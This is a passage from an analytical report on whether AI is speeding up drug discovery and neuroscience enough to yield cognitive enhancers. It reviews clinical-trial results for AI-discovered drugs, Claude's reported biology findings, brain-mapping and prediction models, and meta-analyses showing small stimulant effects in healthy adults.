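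*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical development. In a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people, the TNIK inhibitor appeared safe enough to continue testing.

The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease advances.

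Insilico Medicine reported that patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The difference is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. By the sample-size rule for trials, groups that small can reliably detect only very large effects, around d = 0.94. The 60 mg result was also the best of three, and the best of several noisy results usually overstates the drug's true effect.

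Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase 3 trial had taken the drug. The trial will enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat each for a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. The trial should therefore take about 37 months from first dose to main results, twice as long as Insilico needed to get from a new target to a drug candidate.

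Generate:Biomedicines had already begun phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it says it optimised with AI, when Insilico called its own trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a generative AI-driven drug. Insilico's claim is true only if an antibody optimised with AI doesn't count as such a drug.

### Two failures in the nervous system

Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control movement die. The drug missed its main efficacy goal in a phase 1b trial, an early study that included patients. Verge had expected blood levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, to fall, but they rose. The company then moved away from developing its own drugs and began offering its AI platform to partners.

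*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the failure of Verge's ALS drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. One failure is weak evidence about AI, since most ALS drugs fail. It is still relevant to enhancers because Verge was using AI to decide what to change in the human nervous system, which an enhancer developer would also have to do.

Recursion Pharmaceuticals seemed to get a better result with REC-994, a drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In its phase 2 trial, lesions shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent of those on placebo. A trial would need more than 70 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Recursion ended the programme in May 2025, along with two others. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures,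 attributes this partly to limited efficacy.

Recursion has since reported good early results for another drug, REC-4881, in people with an inherited condition that causes many polyps to grow in the bowel. The median patient's polyp burden had fallen by 43 percent after 13 weeks and 53 percent after 25. After REC-994, waiting for a larger trial before judging the drug seems sensible.

### The drug closest to approval

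Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, may soon become the first approved drug that newspapers call AI-designed. The FDA expects to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). More than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu.

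Zasocitinib is an excellent drug, but its success is weak evidence of what AI can do. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation along with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its target, the protein TYK2, was already known, and Bristol Myers Squibb won approval in 2022 for Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

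Zasocitinib was not especially fast either. Nimbus and Schrödinger began working on TYK2 around 2016 and identified the compound in 2020, so a decision in early 2027 would come about 11 years after they started. But the drug does show what good computational chemistry can achieve once researchers know the right target, and an enhancer developer with a well-supported target could hope for the same.

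### How much time AI has saved

Companies have reported large savings in the early stages:

| Company | Work covered | Time taken | Usual time, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia (DSP-1181) | Exploratory research | Under 12 months | About 4.5 years |
| Insilico | Start of project to candidate, on average | 13 months | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Lantern Pharma | Getting a cancer drug to human trials | About 3 years | 4 to 7 years |

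Insilico's figures come from its own *AI Meets IPF*, and Lantern's come from The Pharmaceutical Journal. All these companies have an interest in appearing fast, and each chose the starting point for its own timeline. Building an AI platform may also take years before the first quick project begins. In the 2026 conference analysis, the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first phase 1 trial.

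Still, several companies report similar time savings, and none of the sceptics seriously disputes that this stage has become faster. Saving one and a half to three years would cut a 13-year schedule to between 10 and 11.5 years, which would help patients but is far less than a tenfold speed-up.

Isomorphic Labs, Demis Hassabis's drug company, has been slower than its reputation suggests. It began in 2021. Hassabis first expected human trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026, but as of November 2026 it had still not started any. *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an interview in which the company's president, Max Jaderberg, called real laboratory work "humbling". Isomorphic may be taking on harder targets than its rivals, which could make the wait worthwhile.

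A drug's chance of working in patients matters more than these early savings, and there is little evidence that AI has improved it. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) describes a paper he wrote with Bender, Scannell and others. They compared equal improvements at each stage of development and found that raising the success rate in people, especially around phase 2, helped most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because chemists have plenty of data on binding and can check predictions quickly. They called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

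Shaywitz also cites Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro. She found that about a quarter of all drug–target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets. Koller's company markets itself on its understanding of disease biology, so she has a commercial reason to call biology the bottleneck. But her figure fits the trial results, and it is bad news for enhancers, which probably need a target outside those 37.

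Faster discovery could even leave drug candidates queuing for phase 2 trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where fast cars wait as long as slow ones. The extra candidates help only if a company can afford to test them and they are based on different ideas.

### No known trial of a cognition drug

None of the leading programmes in IntuitionLabs' July 2026 survey aims to improve memory, attention or reasoning in patients or healthy people. The survey covers only selected companies, so it could have missed a small trial of such a drug. Proving that no such trial exists is hard because registries don't label AI-discovered drugs.

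The closest thing to an exception is an ADHD drug candidate that has not been tested in people. Delphi Digital's *AI Drug Discovery*, written for cryptocurrency investors, describes how an AI agent called peptAI designed the candidate, a short chain of amino acids called a peptide, in 24 hours. The peptide was then ready for laboratory testing. A cryptocurrency token linked to the project rose 105 percent before anyone could have learned whether the peptide affects attention.

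DSP-1181, for OCD, and VRG50635, for ALS, show that AI companies are willing to work on the brain. But both drugs were meant to treat recognised disorders, with patients whom developers could recruit. The trials so far therefore provide no direct evidence about enhancement, and the indirect evidence comes mostly from cancer, lung disease and skin disease, where doctors can measure improvement more easily.

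### Would newer AI do better?

These drugs came from older, narrower AI systems. Chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, and DSP-1181 entered trials in January of that year. The programs of that time could rank compounds or search genetic data, but unlike current models, they couldn't plan a research project, critique a badly run experiment or work through the literature. The phase 2 results of their drugs therefore don't show how well a much more capable system would choose targets.

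Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, raised the possibility that the delay has little to do with the technology's limits. Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, said in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once the field has more biological data and faster regulation.

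The reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test in time. If a company started a project with the best AI of late 2026, dosing the first volunteer within a year would be very fast. Phases 1 and 2 would then take about six more years at the industry's average pace, so the company wouldn't learn whether the drug works until late 2033. By then, defenders could say that this AI is out of date too.

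Approval of zasocitinib in 2027 should change few minds about AI, because people had already found and tested its target. The GB-0895 trials will test whether AI can improve an antibody against another known target, and the registry lists their results as due in late 2028 or early 2029. Rentosertib's results in 2029 will be the best single test of an AI-chosen target. Success would show that AI has found at least one new and useful target. Failure would be disappointing, but drugs often fail at this stage.

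A larger set of phase 2 results would tell us more than any single drug can. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29 to 58 percent, results from about 20 drugs would probably be enough to show it. Those could arrive within a few years, since 60 drugs were already through phase 1 by the 2026 count. Confirming a rise to only 40 percent would take about 140 drugs. So if the next 20 or 30 results still look ordinary, this generation of AI has probably not made drugs dramatically more likely to work, though there could be a modest improvement that would take much longer to detect.

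The most encouraging sign that AI could help produce a cognitive enhancer would be a brain disease drug that acts on a target AI discovered and measurably improves patients' thinking. Developing another psoriasis pill faster would be much weaker evidence.

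## What AI has done so far in neuroscience research

AI has greatly sped up several steps of brain research, such as tracing neurons through microscope images and analysing large datasets. There is no good measure of whether the field as a whole is speeding up. Most of the new results map the brain or predict its activity, and very few show how to make a healthy brain work better.

### Claude's biology results

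Some of the most ambitious recent results come from molecular biology research at Anthropic's own laboratory. They have no direct connection to the brain, but they are among the best evidence on whether AI can do a biologist's job, which Amodei's forecast requires.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists had asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude's agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, with some planning and running tasks while others checked them. The agents scored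 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

During a side investigation, one agent was analyzing the DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme when it found a repeating pattern like the one in CRISPR. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Human scientists then tested the repeats in the laboratory and found that they produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

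Nobody knows what the system does. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it can edit genes. They are hopeful because the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. Biologists were in a similar position with CRISPR for its first twenty years. Claude found this system's repeats in less than a day, but finding the repeats was not the slow part of CRISPR research.

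The find may also be less new than it first appeared. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the dispute, and the Bot Mutiny blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen biologist says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. If so, Claude deserves less credit for originality, but it would still have picked out in a day enzymes that specialists thought were worth studying for years.

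The November result on vaults, the hollow particles found in human cells, involved much more laboratory work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) describes who did what:

| Step | What Claude did | What people did | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Searched about 15 billion predicted proteins | Decided to look in bacteria and phages | Not reported |
| Making the proteins | Helped design the DNA | Screened 44 candidates in the laboratory | Not reported |
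| Growing cells | Wrote a flawed plan | Did the laboratory work | Two weeks lost |
| Purifying the particles | Suggested putting the contents of broken cells straight into the separating column | Ran the procedure | About 3 days cut to 90 minutes |
| Working out the structure | Ran the image-processing software | Guided the work and caught a faulty map | First full model in 34 hours and final map about a week later, instead of several weeks |

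Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues report in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* that eight of the candidates formed vault particles. The one they studied most closely has 96 copies of its protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and holds about 25 percent more. So far the researchers have made it only in laboratory *E. coli* and have not shown that it forms in nature, although Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) describes it as "found in prokaryotic cells", meaning simple cells such as bacteria.

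The purification step became dozens of times faster, but the two weeks lost to the flawed plan cancelled out the time saved on about five purifications. The whole project took less than four months, but nobody ran the same project without Claude, so we can't calculate an overall speed-up.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22 to 35 percent of Claude's protein designs attached to their target, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 30 to 45 designs to get ten that attach, instead of 70 to 100. In a second test, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's chemical data in about 20 minutes, and its figure for purity almost exactly matched the laboratory's own.

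The protein designs were expensive because Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. That cost is already falling. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that in just under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 of the programs scientists use for this work run about four times as fast. Someone still has to make and test each protein.

### Mapping the brain's wiring

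AI has probably changed connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, more than any other part of neuroscience. Researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. AI software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

John White and colleagues traced the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons by hand and published the result in 1986, after more than ten years of work. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, roughly 460 times as many. People still had to make some 3 million corrections to the AI's tracing, which took an estimated 33 person-years, but nobody could realistically have traced all the neurons by hand.

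In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. Before cutting the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare a neuron's activity with its connections.

Even with excellent software, the physical work takes a long time. Photographing that cubic millimetre took about six months, and a whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large, so the same microscopes would need about 250 years at that pace. Engineers are building faster microscopes, and laboratories can run many at once.

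A complete wiring map doesn't show how to improve a brain. Biologists have had a map of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still can't fully explain its behaviour. To find out why one mouse remembers better than another, researchers would need to compare maps from many mice, and each map is a huge project.

### Predicting neurons and people

Other researchers train AI to predict what neurons will do. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a model on more than 900 minutes of neural recordings from eight mice watching films. The model could predict how neurons in the visual cortex would respond to new films and to patterns unlike anything in its training. With a little extra recording from new mice, it could predict their neurons' responses too.

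Scientists can save time by trying thousands of images on the model and then showing a live mouse only the most interesting ones. But the model learned from normal mice looking at things, so it has no information about how a drug changes the brain and can't predict whether a compound would improve memory. To build a model that could, researchers would have to record brain activity in many animals given many different compounds.

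The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models like this will help them understand how brains work. The sceptics have a point, since a model can predict a neuron's response very well without anyone knowing why the neuron responds that way. However, a developer of cognitive enhancers might not need an explanation if a model could reliably predict which compounds help people think better.

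Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025), is the closest thing to a model of healthy human thinking. Binz and colleagues built it by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did in nearly every case.

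Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers then gave Centaur a short-term memory test. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat up to 256. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to test enhancers on a simulated person, because the simulation would need to have a real person's mental limits, which are what an enhancer is supposed to change.

### AI agents as analysts and advisers

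Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question, then spends up to 12 hours repeatedly analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. In *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025), scientists who had worked with it estimated that a typical long run did as much as they would have done in six months. The paper reports seven findings, some of them in neuroscience. Three of the seven matched results that human researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not seen.

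Users estimated the six months themselves, and they have to spend some of the saved time checking the answers. Independent scientists judged 79 percent of the statements in Kosmos's reports accurate. Statements that combined evidence into an interpretation did worst, with only a little over half correct, and these matter most for choosing a drug target. Newer models probably do better, but a team that spent four years on a false lead would lose far more time than Kosmos had saved it.

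The Allen Institute, which produced much of the MICrONS map, began working with Anthropic on similar agents in February 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes the aim as having agents take over slow analysis and coordination so that people can make the discoveries. Anthropic (2026) called turning biological data into validated insights "a fundamental bottleneck". If that is right, the agents could help a great deal, though neither source reports measured time savings.

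AI can also help scientists choose experiments by predicting their results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested language models and 171 neuroscientists on pairs of research summaries, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time, and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

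A laboratory with funding for only ten of a hundred possible experiments could use this skill to rank them. But every summary in the test came from a published study, so someone had already judged the question worth asking and the result worth publishing. Untested ideas for an enhancer are likely to be harder to judge, because most won't work and the literature contains few similar cases.

### Why AI research speeds up more easily

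When neuroscientists explain what holds AI back, they start with data. An essay listed by The Transmitter argues that the first foundation models of the brain were possible only because some areas of neuroscience had already agreed on standards for combining data, and that AI "cannot do that work for us". A model can't easily learn from two laboratories' data if, for example, one records from the visual cortex of mice watching films and the other records from the hippocampus of rats running through a maze, with different equipment and different ways of labelling the results.

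AI can translate file formats and may be able to correct for some differences in equipment. But scientists have to agree on what to record before they run the experiment, and reaching that agreement takes persuasion as well as intelligence.

The experiments are also slow. Researchers have to breed the animals, operate on them and train them, often for weeks, before they can record anything. In AI research, by contrast, an experiment is a program that may finish within an hour, and other researchers can run the same program.

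*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how good AI has become at choosing experiments under these easier conditions. It tested 20 AI models on eight AI research problems, along with 24 human experts, at least two per problem. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, running one experiment at a time.

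Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, which means it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only eight problems, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores had doubled about every 15 months.

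This result is relevant to brain research because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. That can shorten a chain of experiments that each depend on the last, which extra laboratories can't do. Suppose a project on mouse memory takes ten successive three-month rounds of experiments, or two and a half years. A researcher who was 2.3 times as efficient would finish in about 13 months.

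Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to experiments on mice. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, and brain experiments usually have neither. AI developers can also train a model by having it run huge numbers of computing experiments, which isn't possible with animal experiments that take three months. AI will therefore probably get better at AI research sooner than at neuroscience.

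### Amodei's four routes so far

**Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics.** AI can now design molecules that fit a chosen target, and the protein results suggest that it is improving quickly. Most proteins can't cross the blood–brain barrier, so they would make poor enhancers, but AI designs small molecules too. Designing an enhancer still requires a target, and no AI system has identified a molecule in the brain and shown that changing it makes healthy people think better.

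Genetics may help researchers find targets for cognitive enhancers. Okbay and colleagues (2022) compared the genes of about 3 million people and found nearly 4,000 variants associated with more years of schooling. Each has a tiny effect, and some probably work through personality or family background rather than the ability to think. AI is getting better at working out what a variant does. The Transmitter mentions a new model that finds autism-linked variants in parts of the genome that scientists have struggled to interpret. A similar model could help sort the variants linked to schooling into those that affect the brain directly and those that don't. A new drug based on the results would still need full preclinical work and trials.

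**Measuring and changing the activity of neurons.** Measurement has improved greatly, but mostly in animals. In people, the best results restore lost abilities. Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech ALS had made almost unintelligible. AI turned the signals into words and got up to 97 percent of them right. Healthy people can already speak, so they would gain nothing from this implant that would justify brain surgery.

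One experiment with this approach did improve cognition in healthy people. In *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (2025), Cohen Kadosh and colleagues sent a weak electrical current through the scalps of healthy young adults at home. An algorithm chose the current's strength for each person based on their head size and initial attention score. In a follow-up that compared the personalised current with a sham treatment, people who had started with weaker attention improved.

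This result is much closer to an enhancer than any brain map is. But the study was small, and the benefit appeared on a test of attention, mainly among people with the most room to improve. The result is not evidence of better reasoning. Other groups could try to repeat the study within months, because the equipment already exists and the effect appears quickly.

**Computational neuroscience.** AI models now predict neural activity and human choices well, and some neuroscientists want to treat artificial networks as a kind of laboratory animal that they can alter freely. No one has yet used such a model to find out what limits memory or reasoning in a healthy adult. Even with a convincing theory, researchers would still have to find a drug or device that acts on the limit it identified. An artificial network can't help much with that, since it has no brain chemistry for a drug to change.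 Of the four routes, this one is probably the furthest from producing a testable enhancer, although a good theory could help the other three.

**Behavioural interventions.** AI has been tested most directly here, because software needs no preclinical work. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had or were at risk of mental health problems. By the eight-week follow-up, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than among people waiting for treatment. This is good news for patients, but the trial tested a treatment for mental health problems rather than a cognitive enhancer.

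The best evidence in healthy people comes from teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested 194 Harvard physics students and found that they learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-taught class, in less time. The study did not test whether the students became better at learning or reasoning in general.

Without waiting for new discoveries in biology, researchers could randomly assign healthy adults to use an AI coach for six months, then test their memory and reasoning with the coach switched off.

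## How much drugs improve cognition in healthy people

Existing stimulants raise healthy adults' scores on some cognitive tests, but usually by less than half a standard deviation, and researchers have not shown that these drugs improve general reasoning. A new drug would have to do much better to make its users markedly smarter.

### The average effects

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. The participants were healthy, rested adults, mostly in their twenties, who took a single dose and usually began the tests about two hours later. The table gives the average effects as d, and an asterisk marks effects that chance alone would rarely produce.

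| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response) | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating (replacing old information in memory with new) | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
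| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Switching between tasks or rules | −0.02 | 0.02 | One study only |

Methylphenidate has the best evidence, though its results for recall come from only four studies and those for sustained attention from five. Its effect on inhibitory control loses statistical significance if any one of four studies is removed. Amphetamine's two large effect estimates are unreliable because they average only two or three studies with very different results. Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine produces no improvement, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Amphetamine's overall estimate is the same as methylphenidate's, but much less certain.

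Modafinil's one significant result, for updating, could easily be luck. Even if modafinil did nothing, testing eight abilities would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. (The eighth ability, retrieving facts from long-term memory, had at most two studies per drug.) *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 trials in rested adults and found an overall effect of 0.10, with no difference between abilities.

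The true averages may be even smaller. Another 22 papers did not report the numbers Roberts and colleagues needed, and many of those papers found no effect. When a study tried several doses or levels of difficulty, the team used the highest dose and the hardest version of the test, which probably gave the drugs a good chance to show a benefit.

Earlier estimates were sometimes far higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites an effect of d = 1.4 for methylphenidate from an older meta-analysis, but concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and found an effect of 0.45 on memory after a delay. They also found signs that journals published positive memory results more readily than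 negative ones.

All of these numbers describe the few hours after one pill. When a study gave the drug for longer, Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's results so they could compare it with the others. They found too little long-term data to analyze separately. In 2014, *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* noted that nobody had yet done a long-term study of people who used modafinil or methylphenidate as enhancers. Over years of use, the benefit might fade as the brain adapts to the drug, or small daily gains in learning might add up, but we don't know which.

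### What this means in IQ points

On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations would equal about 3 points and modafinil's 0.12 would equal about 2. Methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention would equal about 6 points, though this doesn't mean that anyone's IQ rose by 6 points.

An IQ test combines many tasks, such as finding patterns, defining words and solving puzzles. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tasks have in common "general ability". A drug can improve performance on one task without changing general ability.

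Suppose an IQ test averages scores on ten tasks, and scores on any two of them correlate at 0.5. A drug that raised scores on one task by 0.42 standard deviations and didn't affect the other nine would raise the total by less than one IQ point. To add 15 points, it would have to raise scores on all ten tasks by about 0.74 standard deviations each. No existing stimulant has an effect close to that size. The meta-analysis covered eight abilities, but they did not include reasoning as an IQ test measures it.

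Even a drug that improved performance on every task might do so by making people try harder. Someone who concentrates on a boring test for the full hour scores higher than someone who gives up after forty minutes. That extra effort is useful at work, but it would not help people understand a problem that was too hard for them even on a good day.

### Effort, sleep and exams

Brain scans suggest that effort and wakefulness explain much of what stimulants do. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared scans from 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. Those 337 differed from the others in brain regions involved in wakefulness and the expectation of reward, but not significantly in the regions that direct attention. The team then gave methylphenidate to five healthy adults and saw the same main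 changes.

Stimulants were also associated with better school grades and test results in children who had ADHD or slept too little. Among children without ADHD who slept enough, those taking stimulants had no better grades or test scores, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster. Parents and doctors had decided which children took the drugs, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks, such as maths homework, feel more worthwhile. If they are right, the small average effects in the drug studies are unsurprising, because most volunteers were rested and had agreed to concentrate.

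People who take the drugs may overrate them. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) describe their double-blind study of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts. They found no effect on any of many tests, including tests of memory and creativity, though the study was too small to detect effects smaller than medium. Kay and colleagues cite evidence that people on stimulants can believe they did better when they did not.

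*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) was the first placebo-controlled study of exam performance. In it, 75 healthy students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took a 60-question exam on them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

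The title claims more than this result can support. The students who took the drug before the exam scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher than the placebo group, close to methylphenidate's best results in the laboratory. Researchers would need more than 120 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably, and these groups had about 25. Sambeth and colleagues' Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but such analyses depend partly on how large an effect the researchers expect in advance. The study makes a dramatic improvement in exam results unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

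### An experiment on hard problems

Most laboratory tests are much simpler than the work people hope a smart drug will help with. In *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, Battleday and Brem (2015) thought simple tests might hide some of modafinil's benefits, because the drug helped more consistently on complex tests in the studies they reviewed. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a task that is hard even for computers, and the result was discouraging.

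In the knapsack problem, a person is given items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack the most valuable combination within a weight limit. Starting with the items worth the most per kilogram doesn't always work. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg box worth $90 and two 5 kg boxes worth $70 each. The 6 kg box is worth the most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for another box, while the two 5 kg boxes fit together and are worth $140. With 10 or 12 items, as in the experiment, there are hundreds or thousands of combinations, so it helps to search systematically.

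Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in random order and in identical capsules. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one it was. Ninety minutes later, the participants tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The computer added up the weights and values, so the task did not depend much on arithmetic.

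Participants found the best combination in about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The value they packed fell slightly on the drugs, apparently by about 0.3 percent of the maximum. But they worked considerably harder:

| Drug | Extra time per problem | Extra moves per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
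| Modafinil | 9 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

A move means putting an item in or taking one out. When people took methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones when they took a placebo.

Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average value gained per move. It fell on all three drugs, by as much as it would if the problems were 1.5 steps harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. This measure somewhat exaggerates the decline, because anyone who makes more moves to reach the same result gains less per move, even if they think just as well. The first full knapsack each person packed is better evidence. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that people had begun to choose more randomly.

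People whose moves were more productive than average after a placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. This finding needs repeating in more than 40 people, but it suggests that stimulants may not make very able people more able.

The participants also took standard cognitive tests, and neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would change their knapsack performance. A company that chose its enhancer by standard test scores could therefore pick a drug that did nothing for complex work or made it worse. The experiment tested one kind of problem and one fairly high dose of each drug, in people with no history of taking such drugs. A regular user who has found a suitable dose might do better.

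### Are much better drugs waiting to be found?

Amodei's guess that many more drugs like caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin remain undiscovered is probably true, but it is modest, since those drugs mainly help with alertness or focus. They provide little evidence about whether a drug exists that would greatly improve reasoning. Modafinil and Ritalin also both increase the activity of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, so the three drugs aren't three independent discoveries.

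One reason for optimism is that existing drugs act on only a small fraction of the proteins made from our roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there is still plenty of room for new mechanisms. Chemists have also tested very few of the possible molecules. A common rough estimate is that 10⁶⁰ small molecules could have the general properties of a drug, far more than anyone could ever make. But the number of molecules matters less than the number of useful ways they can act on the brain, since a million new compounds that all raise dopamine would probably run into the same limits as methylphenidate.

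Researchers have also made little effort to find enhancers for healthy people. Companies developed the existing drugs for patients, and they have little reason to test them on healthy people because they are banned from advertising off-label uses. Roberts and colleagues had hoped to include the racetams, a family of drugs that some people take to improve memory, but found only one study that met their criteria. The lack of a strong enhancer is therefore weaker evidence against finding one than it would be if hundreds of companies had looked and failed.

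The best reason for optimism is that human brains can evidently work much better than the average one does. About 2 in 100 people score above 130 on an IQ test, two standard deviations above the average, and most of them seem to have no obvious health problems as a result.

Much of that difference probably arises while the brain is growing. Many of the genes linked to intelligence help build neurons and their connections, and much of that building is finished by adulthood. We can't work out how to improve an adult brain just from knowing which gene variants help a brain develop well. But adult brains still form new connections and insulate existing ones as people learn, so a drug that assisted those processes might have lasting effects. It would have to strengthen useful connections without causing seizures or uncontrolled cell growth.

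The record of existing drugs is also discouraging. Scientists discovered in 1929 that amphetamine keeps people awake, but after about a century of research, only modafinil had passed rigorous tests of cognitive enhancement, according to Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower*. Modafinil's average effect size in rested people turned out to be about 0.1. The same article mentions a study in which methylphenidate did not improve the test performance of healthy older volunteers.

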